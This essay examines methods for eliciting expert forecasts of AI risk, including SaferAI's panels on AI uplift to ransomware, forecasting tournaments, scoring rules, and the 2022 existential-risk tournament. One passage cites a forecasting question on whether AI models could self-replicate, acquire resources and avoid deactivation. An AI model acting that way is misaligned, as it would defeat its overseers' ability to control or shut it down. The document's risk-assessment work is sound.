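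Other parts of that discussion, which Murray and colleagues summarise by topic, dealt with evidence. On whether AI would bring more groups into ransomware, some panellists argued that the main barrier isn't technical. Most attackers work as affiliates of an established gang, and one gang, LockBit, had asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could work alone with old, freely available ransomware code, which drew the objection that victims pay only gangs with a reputation. Panellists can check the claim about the deposit more easily than they can establish how much reputation matters.

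One of the widest disagreements was over whether victims would pay. Some panellists thought that an AI system good at hacking would also help negotiate ransoms. Others doubted it, arguing that recent training methods can make a model much better at technical work without making it a better writer. They added that company policy often determines whether a victim pays, and that police have professional negotiators.

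### Whether second estimates are better

Organisers have to use questions with known answers to judge whether discussion improves estimates, as they do with Delphi's rounds. In their pilot paper, Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Anca Hanea and three co-authors as evidence that discussion makes estimates more accurate. All four also helped write the guide to the IDEA protocol, so it would be worth having confirmation from people with no stake in the protocol.

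People who answer a question twice may do better the second time simply because they reconsidered it. To measure the effect of discussion, an organiser has to let some panellists discuss the question while others reconsider it alone, then compare the two groups' errors. If discussion improves estimates only slightly more than reconsidering alone, it might not justify the effort of getting busy specialists into the same meeting.

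Even a good result for IDEA would apply only partly to AI risk. Discussion helps when it spreads knowledge that only some panelists have. But perhaps nobody on the panel knows much about whether an AI system would help a criminal gang write malware, and then a meeting can produce false consensus as easily as a Delphi can.

Neither SaferAI study had known answers to score estimates against. In their methodology, Murray and colleagues suggest getting some by registering predictions before researchers run a trial with and without AI. They also mention data from companies that track cyberattacks. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in attacks in which criminals both steal and encrypt data, once AI systems can solve everything in BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software vulnerabilities, and they think those companies would notice the rise. But they warn that AI systems and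 attack figures are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to attribute a change in attacks to a particular level of AI capability.

### The pilot: seven people and fifteen minutes a question

The pilot covered one step of one attack. Panellists imagined a criminal group that had already tricked its way into the systems of a large American company by email, and estimated the chance that it would create working malware. They assumed that the group had full access to a hypothetical AI model, and they read a description of the hardest task the model could solve. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles whose difficulty is measured by the fastest human team's time. The five tasks in the pilot ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. The organisers told panellists that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

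Each task in the pilot took fifteen minutes: seven and a half to read the material, estimate and write a short rationale, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. Murray and colleagues list the short time among the pilot's limitations. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, observe that most people who design elicitations have to balance best practice against practical limits of this kind.

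Eleven of the twenty invited experts accepted. Two then had to cancel and two left after an hour, so seven answered every question. The organisers excluded two more after learning, in conversations following the workshop, that they had misread the question. The published estimates cover five people who answered everything and two who stopped after the second task, which matches this count. Pierre-François Gimenez, one of the paper's authors, is also listed as a participant.

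The panel worked in two groups, because larger groups tend not to use everyone's opinion. The organisers put people from the same institution in different groups. These are each group's averages, calculated from the published individual estimates.

| Hardest task the AI can solve (time for the fastest human team) | Group A, before discussion | Group A, after | Group B, before discussion | Group B, after |
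|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30% | 28% | 42% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 43% | 42% | 27% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40% | 39% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 52% | 58% | 34% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% | 72% | 38% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues conclude from the combined answers that the AI models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve all of Cybench, they estimate 40% to 65%. The second range is based on five people, and none of their final answers on the hardest task fell between 38% and 70%. The average of those five answers is 58%, at least 12 percentage points from any of them.

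The clearest benefit of the discussion was catching an apparent mistake. On the easiest task, one member of group B first answered 75% and changed it to 30% after the discussion. The panellist's reason wasn't recorded, but 75% is the chance of failure without AI, so they may have answered the question backwards. That revision accounts for nearly all of the change in group B's average. The discussion didn't catch the two misreadings that led to exclusions, which the organisers learned about only after the workshop.

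Most other revisions were small. Of the 29 pairs of first and second estimates, ten didn't change, twelve changed by three points or less, and seven by five points or more.

On the two hardest tasks, discussion brought members of the same group closer together while the groups moved further apart. For the task that took humans about four hours, group A's first estimates were 40%, 55% and 60%, and its second were 55%, 60% and 60%. The two members of group B went from 32% and 35% to 33% each. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points.

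Group A had settled on the argument that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI system that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B had settled on the argument that real malware is messier than puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get good results from an AI model. Both arguments are sensible, and panellists could have found reasons for either in the material they received. Murray and colleagues conclude that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may be which measurements matter for the real world. They think trials that directly measure how much AI helps attackers would reduce the disagreement, but adding more puzzles to benchmarks wouldn't.

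Running two groups was therefore one of the pilot's best features. For the hardest task, the organisers would have reported 38%, with everybody in agreement, if they had run only group B, and 72% if they had run only group A. A regulator who hires one panel cannot tell how much of its agreement comes from the evidence and how much from the argument that caught on in the meeting.

The first estimates were also less independent than they look. Panellists discussed each task before starting the next, so by the fifth task they had heard the same few colleagues four times. One member of group B explained a *first* estimate on that task by writing that the discussion had suggested asking whether the puzzle was "representative of a real network environment". The influence may have started by the second task, when every first estimate in group A was at least 35% and every one in group B was at most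 30%. If discussion had no effect and the seven people had been sorted into groups at random, the chance of all group A's estimates being above all group B's would be one in 35. This is weak evidence, because the calculation came after noticing the pattern, but it is consistent with one short discussion having already divided the panel.

Panellists also told the organisers that they felt inclined to raise their estimates with each task, since the tasks came in order of difficulty. However, one member of group A gave a first estimate of 55% on the second task and 40% on the third, which had taken humans longer but struck this expert as more tedious than creative. Organisers could measure this effect by giving different panellists the tasks in different orders.

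Finally, the panel asked many questions about the scenario itself, including how good the victim's defences were, how long the attackers had, how skilled they were at using AI, and whether the model could solve a task every time or only once. In their later methodology, Murray and colleagues answer the last question by specifying that the model solves the task more than nine times in ten and usually fails at anything harder.

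### The ransomware study: nine people and fifty estimates each

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the ransomware study, and nine accepted. Murray and colleagues call this a convenience sample. At least three of the paper's co-authors had taken part in the pilot.

The panellists estimated ten numbers for an attack on a small or medium-sized company, including how many groups would try, how often each would attack, the chance of success at each step, and the size of the ransom. They estimated each number for five levels of AI capability, making fifty best guesses, each with bounds, a confidence level and a rationale. They worked on their own schedule in both rounds and met online in between for a discussion run by superforecasters. Murray and colleagues estimate that one risk model takes an expert up to a month of part-time work, so they don't ask about any step that already succeeds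 at least 85% of the time without AI. Human experts worked on only one of the study's nine attack scenarios. For the others, the team used simulated experts, who are covered in a later section.

This schedule corrects a weakness of the pilot. Everyone finished all fifty first-round estimates before any discussion, so no one's first answers reflected a colleague's argument.

Panellists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. As the imagined AI became more capable, disagreement about quantities grew, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may partly be an effect of the scale, since a probability can't exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no such limit. Large estimates then strongly influence the result. In the human panel's forecast of total yearly damage,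 the average lies above the range that covers the middle half of possible outcomes, so a regulator who looks only at the average is mostly learning about a minority of very high estimates.

The study also examined whether panellists were more uncertain when their best guesses were further from the group's average. For each expert, Murray and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the width of the intervals and this distance. An expert whose intervals were widest where they differed most from the group would score close to 1. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Murray and colleagues conclude that some experts adjust their uncertainty appropriately, while others may be consistently overconfident or underconfident.

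The scores show that some panellists' uncertainty had little to do with how unusual their answers were, but they are poor evidence of overconfidence. A rank correlation doesn't change if every interval becomes ten times narrower, so a very overconfident expert could score as well as a careful one. The measure also uses the raw width of each interval and ignores its confidence level, a problem that rescaling solves. And an expert who gave a narrow interval far from the group's answers, and was right, would get a low score. Murray and colleagues also warn that all the experts might be far from the true value and that the score doesn't measure calibration.

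Two odd answers suggest that the panellists were tired or hurried. One panellist gave a value about a third of the baseline without AI, which would mean that AI made the attackers much worse. Murray and colleagues suspect that this person overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of capability. Either answer could reflect a real opinion, since AI tools can get in the way of skilled attackers. A facilitator could find such answers with a spreadsheet before the meeting and ask about them privately, so the panellist would not have to defend a slip in front of colleagues.

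The results section doesn't compare the two rounds, so it doesn't show how far the discussion moved people's estimates or in which direction. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that other experts can say where they disagree.

### Dominance, anchors and the facilitator's job

Panellists who meet for discussion lose some of the protection of Delphi's anonymity. The private second estimate helps, because a panellist can keep quiet in the meeting and still write down a different number. But someone who has listened to a well-known specialist for an hour may be swayed by the specialist's reputation without realising it.

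An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards it, whether or not it is accurate. The 25% baseline was an obvious anchor in the pilot. Panellists needed some starting point because they were asked how much AI would add. But if the real chance without AI was 10%, most of their answers were probably too high, and discussion would not reveal the error because they had all received the same figure. A regulator could ask panellists for their own baseline first, or ask them only how many times more likely success becomes with AI.

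SaferAI ran a one-person test of how readily an expert accepts a supplied number. While preparing a baseline model, Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities. They had deliberately changed three of them, along with the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three.

| Step in the attack | Team's own estimate | False estimate shown | What the expert replied |
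|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's machines | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator control | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that their review process works. But the expert knew that some values might be false, and a panellist given a developer's estimate wouldn't have that warning. The reply of 60% is also ambiguous, because it lies between the true and false estimates. It may have been the expert's honest opinion, or the false 85% may have pulled it up from a lower one. To tell which, the team would have needed a second expert who answered without seeing any number.

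A panel that re-estimates a developer's figure should not see that figure until the first round is over, and preferably not until the second is. The panel can still see the developer's test results. Murray and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own reviewers, who saw a finished baseline model before commenting on it. They suggest having several experts build models separately, which would cost more.

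To limit dominance in the meeting, a facilitator can show the estimates under code letters, so that people discuss the reasons for "estimate D" without knowing whose it is. The facilitator can also ask for the arguments behind the highest and lowest estimates before showing the median, ask junior members to speak before senior ones, and assign someone to argue against whichever way the group is leaning. The pilot needed similar care with its shared online spreadsheet, where panellists typed their first estimates. The paper doesn't mention whether the organisers hid the entries until everyone had finished.

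In the pilot, Murray and colleagues kept each group to about five people so that everyone would be heard. In their later methodology, all the experts discuss their estimates together, and the quieter members of a panel of nine may get little chance to speak.

Facilitators also influence the panel. Murray and colleagues have superforecasters question the panellists' reasoning, which should expose weak arguments. But a superforecaster who presses harder on high estimates than on low ones will teach the panel that high estimates need more defending. The facilitator also chooses what to discuss and may write the summary that panellists read before estimating again. A regulator with the money for two groups could give each a different facilitator and compare the second estimates. It could also ask panellists to explain each changed answer in a sentence, as in a Delphi. The pilot's published record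 lists reasons beside the first estimates only. When one member of group A went from 40% to 55% on the fourth task, the reader can't tell whether that person had learned something or had only noticed that the other two were at 55% and 60%.

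## Forecasting tournaments: scores, prizes and questions that resolve too late

A Delphi or IDEA panel can finish without anyone learning which panellist came closest to the truth. Forecasting tournaments avoid this by asking questions whose answers will become known. A regulator who wants a second opinion on a developer's 2% risk estimate could use a tournament to pick panellists with a proven record, though that record will come from very different questions.

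### From a question to a ranking

The organiser starts with a question and a resolution rule, which states what will count as a yes, by what date and according to which source. For a question about major cyberattacks, the rule might require a named insurer's report for the year to list an attack with losses above $1 billion. Forecasters enter a probability and can change it until the question closes. Once the answer is known, the organiser scores the forecasts, averages the scores over days and questions, ranks the forecasters and invites the best back.

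The usual score is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A lower score is better on both measures.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Logarithmic score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it doesn't |
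|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | No upper limit | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Both are proper scoring rules. To see why for the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports y. The score will be (1 − y)² if the event happens and y² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a score of

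p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = y² − 2py + p = (y − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't contain y, so the forecaster's report can't change it. The term (y − p)² is zero when y equals p and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 30% and 0.25 from reporting 10%. The expected logarithmic score, −p ln(y) − (1 − p) ln(1 − y), is also lowest at y = p.

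### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services, had five university groups compete to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of one group, the Good Judgment Project. Its forecasters worked on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

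The group randomly assigned volunteers to conditions, so differences in results between conditions are unlikely to come from differences between the volunteers. Some volunteers took a 45-minute course that taught them to start from the frequency of similar events and to average several estimates. Some worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and others worked in online teams of up to 25. After the first year the organisers named the 60 best performers superforecasters and put them into five elite teams, a step they call tracking.

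The table gives average scores for forecasts made at different points in a question's life. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared differences between forecast and result for both outcomes, so their scores are twice the Brier score described above. On their scale, someone who says 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
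| Year 1: alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1: alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1: alone but seeing the crowd, probability training | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Year 1: in a team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Year 2: alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2: in a team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Year 2: superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

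The superforecasters did about as well in a question's first week as untrained people working alone did in its last. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if their success had been luck. In a 2015 article, *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, Mellers and her colleagues report the same for two years in a row. It is less clear how much tracking itself contributed, because the organisers left none of the 60 in ordinary teams for comparison and the superforecasters worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against about 1.6 in regular teams.

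One question from the first year shows how forecasters with good records can score badly when an unlikely event happens. Forecasters were asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, based on how often such events usually happened over four months, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as a yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, about what a steady forecast of 15% would earn, while untrained people working alone did better, at 1.31. The teams may well have had better judgment, but one question can't settle that.

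The project is good evidence that some people forecast better than others on questions that resolve within months and give regular feedback. It doesn't show whether their skill carries over to catastrophes decades away, but the 2022 tournament on existential risk provides some evidence on that.

### Prizes for first place

The proof that forecasters do best by reporting honestly assumes that they want the highest expected score, but someone who wants the top prize is trying to finish first. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their true beliefs, even under a proper scoring rule.

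In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance, another thinks it has a 90% chance, and the better score wins a prize. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she puts her chance of winning at 20%. Reporting 95% instead raises it to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens.

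Andrew Landgraf played this way when he won a 2017 contest on the American college basketball championship, run by Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. He later explained that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. That is a reasonable way to win, but it doesn't give an organiser the forecaster's best probabilities for the games.

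Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest rule that picks its winner without an element of chance can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can report infinitely many numbers, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one. They propose a lottery instead. With n forecasters, each starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and that chance rises or falls by 1/n times the gap between their own score and the average of the others' (on a scale where 1 is perfect). In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of the prize if she says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%. Honesty is only slightly better, and who wins is mostly chance. Running one lottery per question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most makes the best forecaster more likely to win as the number of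 independent questions grows.

Prizes and reputation can distort forecasts in opposite directions. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) find that people spread their forecasts out too much in winner-take-all contests. They also model forecasters who mainly want to look well informed. According to the 2006 version of the paper, these forecasters shade their forecasts towards what everyone already believed if the audience takes the forecasts at face value. If the audience expects this, the forecasts aren't shaded but become less precise.

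For a panel on AI risk, reputation may matter more than money. Suppose a panellist thinks a billion-dollar attack has an 8% chance of happening next year, while everyone else says 2%. By the panellist's own estimate, there is a 92% chance that no such attack will happen and that they will look alarmist, so saying 3% is safer. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people who wanted to seem well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. Rare catastrophes are therefore an unfavourable case for truthful reporting, because there is little doubt that a given year will pass without one.

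The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers a flat $150 or $250 a year regardless of accuracy, but it published leaderboards and gave the top performers a title. Its forecasters were somewhat overconfident at every level of confidence. This fits contest theory, but people are often overconfident even with nothing to win, so we can't tell from the project's calibration figures how much of the overconfidence the leaderboards caused.

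### A crowd forecast on the screen

In the project's first year, forecasters who saw other people's forecasts were more accurate than those who didn't, and teams were more accurate than both. Mellers and colleagues take this as strong evidence against those who want forecasters to work independently. However, these scores measure individual accuracy, while a regulator would use the panel's combined forecast. A forecaster who copies a good average improves their own score without improving the average.

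Copying can even make the average worse. Suppose 100 people make forecasts with independent errors of the same typical size. The errors largely cancel, so the typical error of the average is one-tenth as large. Now suppose the first ten forecast independently, the next fifty copy the average of those ten, and the last forty forecast independently. Each of the first ten now counts six times as much as each of the last forty. The typical error of the average doubles, making it only as accurate as the average of 25 independent forecasts, although the fifty copiers probably all score better than they would have alone. Mellers and colleagues mention this danger, which they call "mindless 'herding'".

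GJ Open, a public forecasting site, has leaderboards that rank people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Copying the crowd then gives no advantage, but it is still the safe choice for someone who knows nothing about a question. Someone who wants to reach the top has to differ from the crowd, which again tempts people to exaggerate. The organiser can instead keep the first-round estimates, collected before anyone sees the crowd's forecast, and combine only those if the later ones cluster.

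### When the right answer is a fraction of a percent

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, reporting a probability of y when the true probability is p adds (y − p)² to the expected score. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 0.1% has overstated the risk tenfold, but this adds only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Someone who says 60% on an ordinary question scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The difference due to luck on that one question is about 2,500 times the expected penalty for the tenfold error.

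Answering 0% raises the expected penalty even less, by 0.000001. Over 200 independent questions whose true probability is 0.1%, there is an 82% chance that none of the events happens, in which case a person who answered 0% every time scores better than one who gave the correct 0.1%. A regulator who picked panellists from such a leaderboard would be choosing people who dismiss rare risks.

The logarithmic score does better here. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% has an expected penalty of 0.0067, about 80 times the Brier penalty, and answering 0% risks an unlimited penalty. But that makes the score hard to use for prizes, because forecasters paid according to it would sometimes owe the organiser money. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no contest can both make honesty strictly best and favour forecasters in the order of their logarithmic scores. Their lotteries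 therefore need a bounded score such as the Brier score, which barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events. A forecaster who correctly says 0.1% beats one who says 1% in 50.004% of lotteries. It would take about 150 million such questions to give the better forecaster an 84% chance of winning more of them.

Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs tournaments and expert panels. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he admits that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events and that the published figures could be too high or too low.

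### Nearer questions as stand-ins

Many of the questions that matter most for AI risk won't resolve for decades, if ever. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that tournaments are poorly suited to producing useful forecasts about such risks, partly because feedback comes slowly and good short-run substitutes are hard to find.

To find questions that resolve sooner, Karger's institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. One group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the other at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic, and that the organisers asked how each group would change its estimate if particular events happened by 2030. Learning the answer to the best question they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of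 the 25-point gap.

One of the questions was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics said a yes would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave a yes only about a 1% chance, so they were about 99% confident that the question would barely change their estimate. The groups disagreed less about the far future. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. If much of the dispute is about timing, questions that resolve by 2030 can't settle much of it.

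Stand-in questions don't give forecasters a new reason to herd, because events supply the answers. But forecasters who score well on them are not necessarily good at the real question. A regulator checking the yearly risk of a cyberattack is in a better position than someone asking about 2100, because some of the steps in the risk model can be tested within months. Panellists could register forecasts of an uplift trial's results before it starts, as Murray and colleagues suggest, and those who do well would earn some trust on that step.

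### Forecasting the other team

Reciprocal scoring can score forecasts without waiting for the question to resolve. The organiser splits good forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person for how close their forecast is to the other team's median. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) expect this to produce honest, careful answers, because forecasters who think the other team will work hard to find the truth have to do the same to match its median.

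Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a question about how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They can all say 0 without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick web search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, since anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer remains stable if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always makes a full effort, and if everyone believes that careful work leads to the same number. That second belief is doubtful for AI risk, since the 22 people above put in plenty of work and ended up almost as far apart as they began.

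Even careful, well-informed forecasters can have a reason to herd when they are scored on how closely they match each other. Suppose everyone has read the developer's report, which points to 2%, and each person has also found some evidence alone. One forecaster's own evidence points to 8%. She trusts both sources equally, so she estimates 5%. She expects the others' private evidence to average about 5%, and they have read the report too, so she expects them to settle halfway between 2% and 5%, at 3.5%. Reporting 3.5% should therefore score better than reporting 5%. If she expects the others to make the same allowance for each other, she should go down to 2.75%, and each further step takes her closer to 2%. If everyone follows this reasoning to its end, they all report the developer's figure, and the result reflects none of their private evidence.

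The model in Karger and colleagues' paper rules this out by assuming that forecasters start with no shared information, so each person's own finding is also the best guess of what others will say. It also assumes that forecasters care somewhat about the truth for its own sake, which would help. In the invented case, if all the forecasters cared about the truth as much as about the prize, she would stop at 4%. The paper's practical remedy is to use big teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a given fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so a forecaster can safely use it. Big teams offer less reassurance when the fact comes from an unpublished test result that only two or three specialists have seen.

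Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon have known answers. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. They randomly told some that the most accurate forecaster would win $100, others that the prize would go to whoever came closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the rest, the control group, that the winner would be drawn at random. The group offered the prize for matching superforecasters was as accurate as the group offered it for accuracy on the main measure, slightly less accurate on a second measure that used the full range of each forecast, and more accurate than the control group on both. This is encouraging, but the participants knew that the panel had a strong record on similar questions, and nobody has a record on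 AI catastrophes.

The second study is closer to what a regulator would do. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths with and without eleven policies, such as a mask mandate, and with two bundles of policies. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Karger and colleagues see this as a sign that the method gives stable answers.

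The teams agreed with each other, but their forecasts of deaths were too low. Their median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, with a 95% chance that the total would stay below 300,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September that year. Other forecasts from that time were also too low, so reciprocal scoring didn't necessarily cause the error. Still, both teams were reading the same published models and news, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. Later research supported the teams' low ranking of bans on large gatherings, but has found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they ranked as the most effective single measure.

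A survey after the tournament found direct evidence of herding. Of the 19 forecasters who completed it, seven said they didn't always report their true beliefs. Seven also said they had used their own team's median as a good stand-in for the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate". Four thought the other team might be biased, and three had held back because they might know something the other team didn't. Those who departed from their beliefs put the difference at only 15% on average. But each team could see its own median on the platform after four days of working alone, which made herding easy. An organiser could let team members share evidence and arguments but hide the team's numbers until the end.

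### Predicting what experts will say later

Another substitute is to ask what experts will conclude once they have more evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it launched in June 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI would write prizewinning novels, outdo any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. The question asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality.

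The institute's first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. In November 2025 a reader objected publicly that the experts had forecast what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best match to events. A scenario can be the best match without coming true in full. More seriously, the expected share of panellists who will choose a scenario isn't the probability of that scenario. The reader compared it to an election forecast, in which a candidate's expected share of the vote, say 55%, isn't the candidate's chance of winning. After a second reader took up the point, the institute changed its report and announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

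Two invented panellists show how much the two readings can differ. One is sure that AI progress will be hard to classify and that 25% of the panel will choose "rapid". The other sees a 25% chance of progress so fast that 88% of the panel will choose "rapid", and a 75% chance of slower progress, after which only 4% will. Both expect "rapid" to get 25% of the votes on average, but the second sees a 25% chance that most of the panel will choose it, while the first sees none.

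The best answer to report also depends on the scoring rule. Witkowski and colleagues explain that people do best by reporting their average expectation under squared-error scoring, but their median under absolute-error scoring. The second panellist would answer 25% under squared-error scoring and 4% under absolute-error scoring without any change of belief.

Forecasters have less reason to herd when they are rewarded for predicting a later verdict than for matching a team that is forecasting at the same time, provided the later judges will know more. A panellist with unusual evidence can then expect the judges to learn of it eventually, and so has a reason to use it now. If no new evidence emerges, the reward goes to whoever best predicts expert opinion. In the institute's panel, the forecasters will also be among the voters, so some may be tempted to vote as they predicted.

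To re-estimate the developer's 2%, a regulator could ask panellists to predict what an inquiry will conclude in three years about how much the model contributed to any major attacks. No panellist should sit on the inquiry, and its members should have access to company logs and police files that the panellists lack. Each panellist should also state their own probability separately. If a panellist's own estimate is 8% but they expect the inquiry to imply 3%, that gap is useful to the regulator, and a single combined question would hide it.

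## The 2022 tournament on existential risk and how its forecasts scored

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament combined most of the features described so far: private first estimates, team discussion, written rationales, scores and prizes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and asked 169 people how likely AI, nuclear war and other causes were to kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly all of it. After four months of discussion, the AI specialists still put the chance of extinction from AI at about eight times the superforecasters' estimate.

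### Who took part, and in what order

The tournament almost certainly had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though accounts disagree. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

Neither group was a random sample. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. He also said that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the full report as finding that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with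 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote a rationale at every stage, and together they produced more than five million words.

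Every participant answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 questions about nearer-term events. The organisers spent about six months on the definitions, and Karger mentions three pages on what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. These definitions should have prevented much of the confusion over thresholds that affected the large Delphi study.

The organisers offered money for both persuasion and accuracy. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. For dates after 2030, the organisers used a modified version of the reciprocal scoring described earlier. Participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the score depended on those predictions. A participant who thought the risk was 10% could say so and still score well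 by correctly predicting that others would say 1%. This removed a reason to herd, but it also meant that refusing to change their mind did not lower anyone's score.

### The AI estimates

Hadshar reports these median forecasts from the end of the tournament. Catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
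|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' extinction forecasts was widest for 2100 in percentage points, but widest for 2030 as a ratio. The experts' probability was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. The ratio matters to a regulator who multiplies a probability by the size of a loss, because the expected loss differs by the same factor. Such a regulator also cares more about the next few years than about 2100, so for this purpose the two groups disagreed more than the headline figures suggest.

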